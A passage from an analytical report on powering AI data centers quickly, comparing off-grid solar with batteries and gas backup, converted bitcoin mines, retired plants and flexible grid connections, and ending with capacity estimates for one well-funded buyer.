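| Masdar, Abu Dhabi | 5.2 GW of solar, 19 GWh of batteries | Announced January 2025, due in 2027 | Feeds the grid |
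| Average US solar plant | Varies | 1.44 years | Trade association's figure |

Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state-owned renewable energy company, designed its project to deliver a steady 1 GW. The project has government backing, a desert site and a state utility as its customer, but it is still scheduled to take more than two years. A private company is unlikely to build a gigawatt of round-the-clock solar much faster.

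Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* argues that small solar plants save time because they use low-voltage transformers, which are easier to get than high-voltage ones. This helps less at 400 MW because the panels are spread over several square miles, and the site has to raise their output to medium voltage to carry it to the computers. If one transformer serves 4 MW of panels, the solar field needs 100 of them, in addition to those at the computer halls and batteries. Buyers of similar pad-mount units already wait more than 40 weeks.

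### Sizing a system for a steady 100 MW

A data center that draws 100 MW around the clock uses 2,400 MWh a day. Panels that average 25% of their nameplate capacity produce 6 MWh a day per megawatt, so the site needs at least 400 MW of them. If the panels can carry the full load for 8 hours a day, the batteries must supply 1,600 MWh to cover the other 16.

The 25% figure assumes a sunny place and panels that turn to follow the sun. The world's panels averaged only about 12% in 2025, judging by SolarPower Europe's figures for output and capacity. At that rate the site would need over 800 MW of panels.

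Batteries also lose some of the energy that passes through them. If they return 80%, the panels have to produce 2,000 MWh to deliver 1,600 MWh at night. The extra 400 MWh a day takes another 67 MW of panels.

S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) estimates that a 627 MW data center in West Texas would need 2,705 MW of panels and a 903 MW battery that lasts 10 hours. Per 100 MW, that is 431 MW of panels and 1,440 MWh of storage, similar to the 520 MW and 1,900 MWh for Masdar's design.

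S&P Global puts solar at $1,118 per kW and a 10-hour battery at $2,103 per kW, or about $210 per kWh of storage. The 400 MW of panels cost $447 million and the batteries $336 million, about $780 million in total. Enough gas engines for the same load cost $210–250 million, including spares. The difference is roughly half a year's rental revenue, so solar has to start about six months earlier than gas to make up for it. Fuel savings of perhaps $25–35 million a year shorten the required head start only slightly.

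Ordinary solar farms take 5 to 7 acres of land per megawatt, so a 400 MW farm covers 2,000 to 2,800 acres, or three to four square miles. A solar farm to power a 1 GW data center would need an area larger than Manhattan.

**Cloudy weather** is a bigger problem than night. If the panels produce only 30% of their usual output for three days, the site falls short by 1,680 MWh a day, or 5,040 MWh in total, on top of the 1,600 MWh it uses on the first night. Covering that with batteries would quadruple the storage and add over $1 billion to the cost. S&P Global says its own design, based on average days, could not fully power the data center through several dark days or when snow covers the panels.

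Other storage may eventually cover the gaps in solar power more cheaply. Crusoe has agreed to buy 12 GWh of iron-air batteries, which store energy by rusting iron and reversing the process. They can run for 100 hours, long enough for most cloudy spells, but their maker, Form Energy, has sold all its output through 2028, according to Spector in *Crusoe taps not one but two novel battery technologies for AI buildout*. Storing hydrogen in underground salt caverns would take too long for a company in a hurry, but *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* calculates that it would save a 1 GW site $1.1 billion a year compared with batteries alone. That is about $125 per MWh, more than many companies pay for electricity, which gives some idea of how expensive it is to cover every gap with batteries.

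### Adding gas generators

Gas generators can cover the dark days for much less. The table uses S&P Global's prices for panels and batteries and $1,700–2,000 per kW for gas engines. It assumes 125 MW of engines for a 100 MW load, the ratio in the 2024 microgrid study.

| Design for a steady 100 MW | Panels (MW) | Batteries (MWh) | Gas engines (MW) | Land for panels (acres) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
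| Solar only, ordinary days | 400 | 1,600 | 0 | 2,000–2,800 | $0.78 billion |
| Solar only, three dark days | 400 | 6,640 | 0 | 2,000–2,800 | $1.84 billion |
| 90% solar | 360 | 1,360 | 125 | 1,800–2,500 | $0.90–0.94 billion |
| 44% solar | 176 | 260 | 125 | 880–1,230 | $0.46–0.50 billion |
| Gas only | 0 | 0 | 125 | 0 | $0.21–0.25 billion |

These sizes are minimums because they don't account for losses or the difference between summer and winter. A site that got 90% of its electricity from solar over the whole year would need more panels and would waste some of their summer output.

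When solar panels supply 44% of the year's energy, the batteries shrink by more than four fifths, because the computers use most of the solar power as soon as the panels produce it. The engines stay the same size as at 90% solar, because they still have to carry the whole load on a dark winter evening.

### The 2024 microgrid study

The study by staff from Stripe, Paces and Scale Microgrids examined these trade-offs with a model that uses a location's weather to calculate how much power the panels produce in every hour of the year. The model then charges and discharges the batteries to match the data center's demand, and starts the gas generators when the batteries run out. The study ran the model for many combinations of equipment and calculated the cost of each, including construction, fuel and upkeep.

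| Power supply | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|
| Large off-grid gas turbines | $86 |
| 44% solar, the rest gas | $93 |
| 90% solar and batteries, the rest gas | $109 |
| Restarted Three Mile Island nuclear plant (estimate) | $130 |

Zeke Hausfather of Stripe told Heatmap that costs climb steeply as the solar share approaches 100%, since the extra panels and batteries are needed only during a few cloudy periods each year. He expected a site with full gas backup to have power at least 99% of the time. The study also modeled a data center that shuts down for 10% of the year, which he thought buyers would find too unorthodox. Their objection would make financial sense, because a 100 MW data center would lose $100–120 million in rental revenue each year, enough to pay for gas backup in about two years.

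The premium for 90% solar is $23 per MWh, or about $20 million a year for a 100 MW site. S&P Global found a much bigger gap, with solar and batteries at $130 per MWh and a combined-cycle gas plant at $61. It assumed a more efficient gas plant than the study did and gave the solar site no gas backup. Even that gap is only $60 million a year, about 5 or 6% of rental revenue, so running costs alone would not deter an AI company.

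The build time is less certain. The study estimated about two years, including one to two for land and permits and one to two for construction, and suggested that motivated builders could go faster. The same authors later gave a figure of 12 to 18 months in North American Clean Energy. Nobody had built such a site in the meantime, so the shorter estimate reflects more optimistic planning.

Since 2024, batteries have become cheaper, and large gas turbines have become more expensive and slower to arrive. Both changes favor solar. BloombergNEF found that the average world price of a complete storage system fell 31% in 2025, to $117 per kilowatt-hour. However, the study compared solar with large turbines that took at least three years to get, and many AI companies now use smaller gas generators that arrive sooner. Brown (2026), in *Solar and batteries can power the world*, expects that by 2030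 solar and batteries could provide 90% of the electricity for most of the world's people at under €80 per MWh, including backup fuel.

### Crusoe and Redwood's site in Nevada

The closest thing to a working example is a small data center in Sparks, Nevada, on the campus of the battery recycler Redwood Materials. It has 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of batteries, which Redwood took from used electric cars. Crusoe supplies the computers in factory-built modules about the size of shipping containers. Redwood says it built the power system in just under four months, and the system has run since June 2025.

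Crusoe (2026) reports that the system was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, leaving about 41 hours without full power. With the grid as backup, availability rose to 99.9%. Spector calls 99.2% commendable for a site powered only by the sun, but below what AI companies normally expect.

How impressive the 99.2% result is depends heavily on how much power the computers used. Latitude Media described the project at its launch as a 1 MW data center with two modules. At 1 MW, the site had panel capacity of 12 times its load and 63 hours of storage. Crusoe counts four modules in the original site. Its planned expansion to 24 modules will bring the load to 20 MW, nearly seven times the original computing capacity, which implies about 3 MW at the start. At 3 MW, the site had panel capacity of four times its load and 21 hours of storage, much like the 100 MW example above, and 99.2% would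 be impressive.

The expansion will test the system less than it seems to, because the grid will have to supply most of the power unless Redwood adds a lot of panels. Crusoe says the new modules will use the same energy system. At 25% of nameplate capacity, its panels average 3 MW, or 15% of the new 20 MW load, and its batteries could carry that load for just over three hours.

Used car batteries avoid import duties, and Redwood says they cost much less than new ones. The company receives about 20 GWh of battery material a year, though not all of it is fit for reuse. In mid-2025 it had just over 1 GWh of storage projects planned, which is less storage than a single site with a steady 100 MW load would need.

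The panels and batteries in Nevada cover about 30 acres. The solar supplier, Erthos, lays panels flat on the ground, so 12 MW fits on 20 acres. At that density, 400 MW would take about 670 acres, a third or less of what an ordinary solar farm needs. But flat panels produce less in winter, when the sun is low and the site is already short of power.

### Why off-grid AI sites chose gas

About 2 GW of onsite generation was running at US AI data centers in mid-2026, and Thomas found that nearly all of it came from gas turbines at four projects. He concluded that developers often promise renewables but almost always build gas first. Fermi America's pictures of its Texas campus show solar panels and wind turbines, yet its first 2 GW will run entirely on gas. Project Jupiter's developers have promised 500 MW of renewables by 2028. If that is all solar, its output will average about 125 MW, less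 than a tenth of what the campus's computers will use.

SEIA's *Why America’s AI Leaders are Pumping Billions into Solar + Storage* says that seven of the ten largest corporate buyers of solar power are technology and data companies. But most of their contracts are with solar farms that feed the grid, so their data centers still need a grid connection.

Lack of land explains why some developers chose gas. xAI could not have found 20,000 acres in Memphis. It doesn't explain why OpenAI's partners chose gas in Abilene, Shackelford County and southern New Mexico, which are sunny and have plenty of open land. According to North American Clean Energy, about 95% of the land in West Texas is private, so a developer there can avoid most federal land approvals.

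Developers often cite reliability. An industry report summarized by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) found that developers prefer gas because customers demand power 99.999% of the time. A gas plant does not provide that on its own either. S&P Global assumes a single combined-cycle plant is out of service about 9% of the time for repairs and maintenance, and Vantage's turbines in Virginia lost power for almost a day in July 2026. The gas plant and the solar plant both need backup, but the solar plant needs it more often.

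Habit also plays a part. Duncan Campbell of Scale Microgrids, who designs such systems, told Heatmap that he had dismissed the idea until the team from Stripe talked him into studying it. Lenders are also wary because they have no large project to judge by. But habit and wary lenders don't explain why xAI also chose gas, since it was willing to try almost anything and could probably have paid for the project without a lender.

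The backup generators are probably the main reason. A company that wants a dependable 100 MW from solar also needs 125 MW of gas generators. Once it has those, and the permit and fuel to run them continuously, it can switch on its computers before any panels are installed. Adding 90% solar would then cost around $690 million and save about $30 million of gas a year. It would also cut pollution and protect the company from rising gas prices, but the data center would not open any sooner. Crusoe seems to have reached a similar view. It uses solar in Nevada and gas turbines at its much larger site in Abilene, and Fierce Network reports that its chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, considers solar and batteries a great fit for smaller data centers.

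The case for solar and batteries is stronger where a company can get generators but not a full permit or a pipeline. Running 100 MW of gas engines all year at 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour emits about 97 tons. If the company accepts a legal limit of 10% of that output, emissions fall to about 10 tons, below even the 25-ton threshold in Dallas and Houston. Truck deliveries of fuel would drop from about 50 a day to an average of five. The site would still need a bad-weather reserve of roughly 55 tankers of liquefied gas to cover the three dark days in the example.

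Such a site could open in stages. The first few megawatts might take four months, as in Nevada, and 100 MW would probably take 12 to 18 months on land that already had its permits. That is slower than renting turbines, about as fast as installing new piston engines, and possibly faster than building a gas pipeline.

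## Sites that already have a grid connection

A company that takes over a working grid connection can skip the utility's queue and needs no generators, gas supply or air permit. Bitcoin miners hold many of the large connections that have changed hands so far. Closed factories and retired power plants have others. Grids may also have room for large customers that agree to cut their demand at peak times.

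### What a bitcoin mine has and lacks

Bitcoin miners compete for new coins by running computers that guess numbers, trillions of times a second, until one fits a set rule. Electricity is their main running cost, so they spent years looking for places with cheap power and spare grid capacity, often in rural Texas. A large mine has land, a substation with its own transformers, and the utility's approval to draw a set number of megawatts. The main transformers matter most, because new ones take years to arrive.

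Little else on the site suits AI. Mining machines sit in sheds or shipping containers cooled by fans, while the newest AI servers draw over 100 kW per rack and need liquid cooling. Mining sends very little data, so the site may lack the fast fiber connections an AI data center needs. Miners also have no backup power, because in an outage they lose only the coins they would have earned. Backup generators cost about $1 million per MW, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, but AI companies increasingly do without them. Many of Meta's own AI data centers have none and aim to run only 99% of the time.

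An AI data center also has less power for its computers than a cryptocurrency mine with the same grid connection. A mine uses nearly all its electricity to run its machines, but an AI site has to reserve some for cooling, losses and safety margins. Galaxy Digital, a cryptocurrency firm, converted 200 MW of grid power at its Helios campus in West Texas into 133 MW of IT power. At that ratio, a 300 MW mine's connection can support about 200 MW of AI computers.

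### Three conversions

| Owner and site | Tenant | First lease | IT power leased (MW) | Delivered | Rest due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific, five campuses | CoreWeave | June 2024 | 590 | 485 MW by November 2026 | Early 2027 |
| Galaxy Digital, Helios, Texas | CoreWeave | March 2025 | 526 | 133 MW by June 2026 | 2027 and 2028 |
| IREN, Childress, Texas | Microsoft | November 2025 | 200 | First of four data centers by September 2026 | Early 2027 |

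**Core Scientific** has converted the most. Its tenant, CoreWeave, is a cloud company that rents out AI chips. Core Scientific shut down some mining machines to free power for CoreWeave, and its own mining fell by 20% in the year to September 2025, according to Blockspace's *Core Scientific releases Q3 2025 earnings, reports 45% boost to AI revenue*.

The work ran late. The company first expected to have 200 MW ready in the first half of 2025, but it did not bill for that much until early 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast in November 2025 and blamed an outside data center developer that was "behind schedule". Many analysts took the developer to be Core Scientific.

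Delivery then sped up. Core Scientific (2026) was billing for 225 MW in the first quarter of 2026, 395 MW in the second and 437 MW by mid-July. Billed capacity grew by about 60 MW a month from the end of March, close to xAI's average rate of adding IT power at Colossus 2. But over the 29 months from the first lease to November 2026, the average was only 17 MW a month.

Core Scientific still had steps to complete after switching on the power. It had energized about 350 MW by the time it published its 2025 results in early 2026, well over the amount it was billing for at the end of March. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Core Scientific Is Quitting Bitcoin Mining* that roughly another 100 MW was being tested in November, and that the company expects to stop mining by the end of the year.

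**Helios** met its schedule, but its first phase was also the easiest. Galaxy mined bitcoin on the site and already had the 200 MW that the first phase needed. Full delivery of that phase took about 15 months from the lease. Galaxy Digital's *Galaxy Completes Phase I Of Its Helios Data Center Campus* calls the second phase, with 260 MW of IT power, "greenfield development", meaning new buildings on empty land. The second phase also needs a new substation.

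Voltgrid News' *Galaxy Digital Registers $1.3B, 349,594 sq ft Helios 5 Building in Texas* (2026) reports that deliveries for the second phase should begin in the second quarter of 2027, and that rent for the third starts in 2028. Galaxy has approval for 1,630 MW at the site, and 830 MW of that has no tenant. A company could lease that capacity today, but using it would require more buildings and probably another substation, so most of the power is unlikely to be usable before 2028.

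**IREN**, an Australian company that also began as a bitcoin miner, buys AI chips and rents them out. Its five-year contract with Microsoft is worth $9.7 billion, or about $9.7 million a year for each megawatt of IT power. Telecompaper's *Iren AI Cloud revenue nearly triples to USD 200 mln* reports that IREN's AI revenue rose from $71 million in the previous quarter to $200 million in the quarter to September 2026, while mining revenue fell from $67 million to $28 million.

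IREN has pushed back its target of more than $4 billion a year in AI contract revenue from the end of 2026 to January 2027, or the end of February at the latest. The delay was unrelated to electricity. Microsoft had asked for a different network design to serve its newest models, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)2027财年Q1电话会* (2026). EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026) adds that Microsoft is reviewing its projects with IREN and two other suppliers, and is dropping some developments it considers risky. Moadel's *IREN Sinks 10% as Analyst Target Cuts Pile Up After Microsoft Delay* (2026) also describes a $6 billion gap in IREN's funding. A buyer with cash might therefore be able to take over a half-finished site with power, which would be faster than converting a mine.

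Construction took most of the time in all three cases. These landlords were building permanent data centers for 10- to 15-year tenants. A company in a hurry could put computers in factory-built modules, as Crusoe does in Nevada, and bring in temporary cooling. xAI needed only 122 days to fit out an empty factory. A mine has no comparable building, but it has the power, so a similar effort might get 100 MW of computers running in about six months, though nobody has yet shown this at that scale.

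### Why miners switch

Core Scientific's accounts show that its own mining lost $12.2 million before overheads in the second quarter of 2026. Mining brought in $21.5 million, and electricity alone cost $17.9 million, or 83% of that.

The company doesn't publish mining revenue per megawatt, but it can be estimated from the cost of electricity. One megawatt of mining running all year uses 8,760 MWh, which costs $438,000 at $50 per MWh. If that cost is 83% of revenue, the megawatt earns about $530,000 a year, leaving about $90,000 after paying for power.

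| Use of one megawatt | Revenue per year | Who pays for electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Mining bitcoin, at $40–60 per MWh | $0.4–0.6 million | The miner |
| Core Scientific's space for CoreWeave | $1.45 million | CoreWeave |
| Core Scientific's space for AMD, from 2027 | $1.8 million | AMD, if on similar terms |
| Galaxy's space at Helios | $1.9 million | Not stated |
| Renting out AI computers | $10–12 million | The cloud company |

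The AI figures are per megawatt of IT power. A megawatt of grid connection supports only about two thirds of a megawatt of IT power, so CoreWeave's rent is worth roughly $1 million per megawatt of connection. That is still more than ten times what mining leaves after the electricity bill, but the landlord has to pay for expensive new buildings out of the rent. Core Scientific has registered a 285 MW data center in Hunt County, Texas, at an estimated cost of $1.3 billion, or $4.6 million per MW.

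Rents are also rising. The chip maker AMD has leased about 530 MW from Core Scientific for 15 years at a base price of more than $14 billion, around a fifth more per megawatt than CoreWeave pays. An AI cloud company could pay much more than that and still make money, because the rent is under a fifth of its revenue.

The Hunt County sale also shows what a grid connection costs on its own. Core Scientific paid about $233 million for the land, which has 430 MW of approved power. That is about $540 per kW, less than a third of the cost of a piston-engine plant. The company still has to pay for the electricity, and the grid operator has approved a schedule that increases the supply in steps.

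### How much mining load is left

*Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Lovins, 2025) cites a US Department of Energy estimate that cryptocurrency mining used 0.6 to 2.3% of US electricity in 2024. The country uses about 4.1 billion MWh a year, an average of 468 GW, so miners drew between 2.8 and 10.8 GW.

The speed of the whole bitcoin network gives a rough check on the department's range. In late 2025 the world's miners made about 1,103 million trillion guesses a second. At an average of 20 joules per trillion guesses, they drew about 22 GW, and at 15 to 25 joules they drew 17 to 28 GW. If a third of the machines are in the United States, the 20-joule average means US miners use about 7 GW, which is near the middle of the department's range.

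The miners Core Scientific, Galaxy, IREN and TeraWulf have leased about 2.2 GW of IT power to AI customers, which needs around 3.3 GW from the grid. Perhaps half of this will replace mining, and the rest will use new capacity, such as the later phases at Helios. Other miners have also signed AI leases, including Cipher, which has leased its Black Pearl site in Texas to Amazon. A reasonable guess is that miners have already committed about 2 GW, between a quarter and a third of US mining load, to AI.

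That would leave around 5 GW, enough for a little over 3 GW of AI computers. This estimate is very uncertain because the Department of Energy's range for the total is so wide. Not all of the remainder is useful, because many mines are small and others are far from fiber lines or rent their land. Some miners also get cheap power because they agree to shut down when the grid is short of power, so an AI company that wants power at all hours may need a new agreement with the utility.

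Perhaps 15 GW of mining takes place outside the United States, some of it in Russia and China, where US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips. A US company could use mines in friendlier countries, but it would have to deal with a different utility and government in each one.

### Closed factories and retired power plants

Aluminum smelters are among the few industrial sites that use as much power as a large data center. They pass a strong current through molten ore day and night. Each ton of metal takes around 14 MWh, so a smelter that makes 250,000 tons a year draws about 400 MW. Most US smelters have closed since 1980, and their substations can remain useful for decades.

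Bitcoin miners found many of these sites first. Riot Platforms built one of the largest US bitcoin mines, with about 700 MW of power, next to a closed Alcoa smelter in Rockdale, Texas. In early 2026 TeraWulf, another bitcoin miner, bought the closed Hawesville smelter in Kentucky, which has a connection of about 480 MW, and plans to use it for AI. Such sites can appear in counts of both mines and old factories, so adding the two counts together may include them twice.

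Ordinary factories are more common but usually have far smaller connections, like the 8 MW that xAI started with in Memphis.

**Retired power plants** have high-voltage lines, a switchyard and land near other industry. TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus in western New York is on the site of a coal plant that closed in 2020. The company first mined bitcoin there. In August 2025 it leased more than 360 MW of IT power to the cloud company Fluidstack, and Google guaranteed part of the rent.

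A plant's lines can physically carry power in either direction, but its old connection agreement covered only sending power out. If a 1,000 MW plant closes and a 1,000 MW data center opens in its place, the surrounding grid loses 1,000 MW of supply and gains 1,000 MW of demand, so other plants and lines have to provide 2,000 MW more than before. The utility has to study this change and may find that the area needs new lines.

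A closed plant's site is easier to use if a company builds new generators there, because they can use the plant's old right to send power to the grid. In PJM, that right generally lapses a year after the plant closes, so owners have to act quickly. Fewer plants are closing, because rising demand makes old ones more valuable and the US government has ordered several to stay open past their planned closing dates. A former plant may still have a large gas supply even if its power lines are no help.

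### Data centers beside working power plants

A data center can also connect behind the meter of a power plant that is already running. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues list about 2,885 MW of such projects in Texas.

| Data center company | Power plant or campus | Power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Comanche Peak nuclear plant | 1,200, reached by 2032 |
| CyrusOne | Freestone gas plant | 380, with an option on 380 more |
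| Crusoe | Goodnight campus | 525.5 |
| CyrusOne | Thad Hill gas plant | 400 |

A data center that draws power from an existing plant avoids the wait for a turbine. But the plant was already serving other customers, and the grid loses whatever power the data center takes. Texas therefore requires a review for plants that were running before September 2025, including a 120-day study of the effect on the grid. Regulators can refuse the arrangement or require the data center to reduce its demand in an emergency.

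This objection is weaker for plants that seldom run. Utilities keep some gas plants for the few hours when demand is highest, and their grid connections go unused the rest of the time. Lovins favors building data centers beside these plants, along with new solar, wind and batteries, an arrangement he calls "Power Couples". The renewables supply most of the electricity, and the gas plant runs when they fall short. The developer gets a connection and a backup generator without ordering either, but still has to build the renewables and can't count on the gas plant when the grid needs it too.

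### Customers that cut their demand at peak times

In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and three colleagues at Duke University measured how much new demand US grids could carry outside their peak hours.

The study used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 regional grids, which together cover about 95% of US peak demand. It assumed that each existing grid could always meet the highest demand already recorded there for that season. It then added a constant new load to every hour and counted any demand above the old peak as power the new customers would have to give up.

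For example, on a grid with a record peak of 100 GW, new data centers might add 5 GW. They can run at full power when everyone else uses 90 GW, but have to drop to 3 GW when everyone else uses 97 GW. The team increased the new load until these cuts added up to a set share of its yearly energy.

| Share of yearly energy given up | New load that fits (GW) | Hours a year with some reduction | Average length of a reduction (hours) |
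|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 85 | 1.7 |
| 0.5% | 98 | 177 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 126 | 366 | 2.5 |

Most of the reductions are partial. Giving up 0.5% of a year's energy is equivalent to 44 hours at zero power, or an average cut of about 25% over 177 hours. In a typical event, a 100 MW data center would have to cover 25 MW for two hours, or roughly 50 MWh. Batteries could supply that. Those planned for Meta's site in Bowling Green, Ohio, would hold more than 13 times as much.

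A company without batteries could slow its computers down instead. Losing 0.5% of the year would cost a 100 MW site $5–6 million in rental revenue, while waiting another year for an ordinary connection would cost it $1–1.2 billion. Data centers that aim for 99% uptime already accept more lost time than this.

The 98 GW is an upper limit on what a grid could accept soon. The study compared total supply with total demand in each region but did not check whether individual lines and substations could carry the power. The line to a particular site may be full even when the region has gigawatts to spare. The averages also hide the worst days, when a cold spell might require deep cuts for many hours at a time.

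Demand has also grown since the study. The Duke study found room for about 18 GW in PJM at the 0.5% level. PJM has since fallen about 6.5 GW short of the capacity it needed to buy for the year that starts in June 2027, and it expects reserves of 14.4% against a target of 20%. A data center that actually cuts its demand adds nothing to the peak, so the shortfall does not contradict the study. But PJM has less room for error if a data center fails to cut its demand, and ordinary growth will use up some of the spare hours.

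Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that flexible demand could easily free tens of gigawatts, but they expect commercial and regulatory problems to slow it down. PJM wants flexible customers to respond automatically to its market, rather than having to rely on operators asking for cuts during an emergency.

Few companies have signed contracts of this kind. In August 2025 Google agreed with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce some of its AI work when their grids were under strain.

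Texas now has formal rules. ERCOT's board approved two new kinds of connection on June 1, 2026, and they took effect on July 11:

- **Controllable demand.** A data center connects at its full size but lets ERCOT reduce its demand when lines are overloaded. In ERCOT's example, a 150 MW site drops to 100 MW. The limit relaxes as the utility builds new lines.
- **A cap on grid power.** A data center with its own new generators can be much larger than its connection. A 1,000 MW site might never take more than 100 MW from the grid.

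ERCOT says the second option is not a faster way to connect, but it does let a site use more power sooner. This option could also make good use of a small existing connection. A company that took over a 100 MW mine and added rented turbines could start with the grid power and increase its load as each generator arrived. The grid would also steady the frequency and cover some generator failures. The company would still need ERCOT's approval for the larger load.

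### Why the supply runs out

Factories make more engines and fuel cells every year, but the supply of old smelters and other sites that already have a grid connection is limited. When CoreWeave leases a converted bitcoin mine, it uses the power around the clock for a decade or more. Its lease at Helios runs for 15 years, with options to extend. Later buyers have to find other sites, and AI companies have taken the best ones first, those with hundreds of megawatts near good fiber lines.

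Many miners have applied for new connections. Lovins reports that Texas had requests for 8 GW of new mining load by February 2025. A request is only a place in the queue, so a company that buys one still has to wait for the utility.

Spare hours on the grid run out more gradually. In the Duke figures, the first 76 GW of flexible demand must cut its use for 85 hours a year. Adding another 22 GW doubles the hours for everyone, and the next 28 GW doubles them again. An early customer avoids the increase only if its contract stops the utility from adding to the cuts as others join.

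## How much power in three, six, twelve and twenty-four months

Published totals for onsite power at AI data centers range from about 2 GW, which counts machines running in mid-2026, to more than 100 GW, which counts everything developers have announced. The power one company could get by a given date depends more on how many spare machines and connections it can find than on these totals.

### Announced, ordered and running

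In mid-2026 Thomas counted 59 US data centers that planned to generate their own power, with a combined capacity of about 90 GW.

| Status in mid-2026 | Projects | Capacity (MW) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53,291 | 60% |
| Permitted | 16 | 32,476 | 36% |
| Under construction | 6 | 1,094 | 1.2% |
| Running | 4 | 1,990 | 2.2% |

xAI's two sites had 1,498 MW of the running capacity, or three quarters. OpenAI's site in Abilene had 360 MW and Vantage's in Virginia had 132 MW.

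The announced total grows quickly because announcing a project costs little. Thomas had counted 56 GW at 46 data centers in February 2026. *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the total had passed 100 GW by October. Since the mid-2026 report, running capacity had nearly doubled, which implies almost 4 GW, and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled, which implies about 4.4 GW. Thomas had expected only 2.8 to 3.2 GW to be running by the end of the year. Some of the increase may come from a change in method, since Cleanview now tracks more than 100 individual plants.

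BloombergNEF found a similar gap between plans and running plants. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that in March the firm counted 2 GW running worldwide and 114 GW planned, with about 7.5 GW under construction. The 7.5 GW is far above the 1.1 GW in the table, probably because the definitions differ. Thomas also gives 7.8 GW for all campuses where any construction has started. At OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, for example, five buildings were going up while satellite images still showed no generators.

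Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders. They exclude announcements and don't treat a permit as proof that a project will go ahead. An order is better evidence of intent, but it may be speculative or for delivery in 2029. The permits Thomas examined name only about 27 GW of equipment, so most of the ordered machines probably don't have a permit yet.

Holbrook and colleagues also say that onsite plants will supply about 3 GW of IT power by the end of 2026, though elsewhere in the article they describe the 3 GW as already running. Colossus 2 needed about 1.5 MW of generators for each megawatt of IT power. At that ratio, 3 GW of IT power needs about 4.5 GW of generators, close to Thomas's October figure.

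### The end of 2027

Thomas expected total running capacity to reach between 5 and 13 GW by the end of 2027. The high figure requires every project with a signed tenant to meet its schedule. It includes all 2.45 GW of Project Jupiter, which Holbrook and colleagues don't expect to have enough gas for full output until mid-2028. Without Jupiter, the high figure falls to about 10.5 GW.

The low figure looks too pessimistic after the October update, but SpaceX has to shut down nearly 1.5 GW of temporary turbines at Southaven by mid-July 2027. Developers must add that much just to keep the total steady. A total of 7 to 10 GW seems more likely than either extreme. The whole US industry would then gain 3 to 6 GW in 2027, and one new buyer would be unlikely to get most of it.

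### One well-funded buyer

The figures below are the author's estimate. They show how much capacity a company could have running if it started in early December 2026, and they rest on these assumptions:

- The company can spend tens of billions of dollars without waiting for a lender. It has no generators or power contracts of its own, but it already has chips or firm orders for them.
- It operates legally in the United States, will use several sites, and can put computers in existing buildings or factory-built modules.
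- It competes with today's buyers, but no other large newcomer starts at the same time.
- A machine counts only once it is connected, permitted, fueled and supplying computers.
- The low figures allow for an ordinary permit process and some failed purchases. The high figures require sites that already have permits and gas, or a very cooperative state.

| Route | 3 months (MW) | 6 months (MW) | 12 months (MW) | 24 months (MW) |
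|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile turbines and trailer-mounted engines | 10–100 | 50–400 | 200–700 | 300–1,000 |
| Stalled projects and used turbines | 0–50 | 0–200 | 100–500 | 200–1,000 |
| New piston engines | 0 | 0 | 0–200 | 600–2,000 |
| Fuel cells | 0 | 0–50 | 50–300 | 300–1,000 |
| Solar and batteries, with backup | 0 | 0–10 | 0–100 | 0–400 |
| Existing grid connections | 0–50 | 25–200 | 150–600 | 400–1,200 |
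| New flexible grid connections | 0 | 0 | 0–100 | 0–500 |
| **Sum** | **10–200** | **75–860** | **500–2,500** | **1,800–7,100** |

Each column includes all the power obtained by that date. To avoid double counting, the table lists engines that the company takes over from another developer only under stalled projects, and engines that back up solar panels only in the solar row. The solar row gives the steady load that a site can serve, not the nameplate capacity of its panels. The table omits new heavy-duty turbines because they would not arrive within two years, although the company might get one near the end of that period by buying a resold delivery slot.

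**Mobile turbines** could supply most of the early power, but permits limit how much. The company might find 400 to 900 MW of TM2500s within six months, but it would still have to connect them and could no longer use the permit exemption xAI relied on. For the first three months it would depend mainly on trailer-mounted piston engines, which are still exempt for up to a year, and trucks could bring enough gas for about 100 MW. Mobile capacity grows slowly after the first year because the best machines will already be taken.

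**Stalled projects** help most when the previous owner already has a permit. Amazon did something similar at a much larger scale when it bought GW Ranch in West Texas, according to *Amazon Is Behind One of the Largest Planned Gas Power Plants* (Thomas, August 2026). The site came with a state permit for 35 turbines and up to 7.65 GW. The filing dates suggest that the developer applied in August 2025 and received the permit in January 2026. The turbines average over 200 MW each and will take years to arrive, so the purchase saves Amazon time on permitting but not on turbine delivery.

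**Engines and fuel cells** supply about half of the capacity by the end of 2028. Crusoe ordered ten small GE Vernova turbines in December 2024 and had ten turbines finished in Abilene by January 2026, so 13 months is a rough benchmark for new machines of this size. Turbine queues have lengthened since, but engine makers still quote similar times. Five manufacturers account for 94% of the equipment Thomas found in permits, so a buyer willing to use a different one may find open production slots.

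The estimate for **existing connections** depends on how many bitcoin mines and half-finished data centers their owners will give up. The high estimate for 24 months, 1,200 MW, would take about a quarter of the roughly 5 GW that US miners may have left. The estimates for flexible connections are even less certain because few utilities have signed such contracts.

The high figures add up to an upper limit that no company should plan on, since every route would have to go well at once. A delay at one site need not affect the others, so the sum of the low figures is probably too low. The next table therefore includes a most likely figure. IT power in the table is capacity divided by 1.5, the ratio at both Colossus 2 and the Helios bitcoin mine conversion.

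| | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT power, low to high (MW) | 7–130 | 50–570 | 330–1,670 | 1,200–4,700 |
| Most likely IT power (MW) | 40 | 150 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Recent Nvidia chips it could run | 18,000 | 70,000 | 280,000 | 920,000 |
| Equivalent number of H100 chips | 47,000 | 180,000 | 700,000 | 2.4 million |

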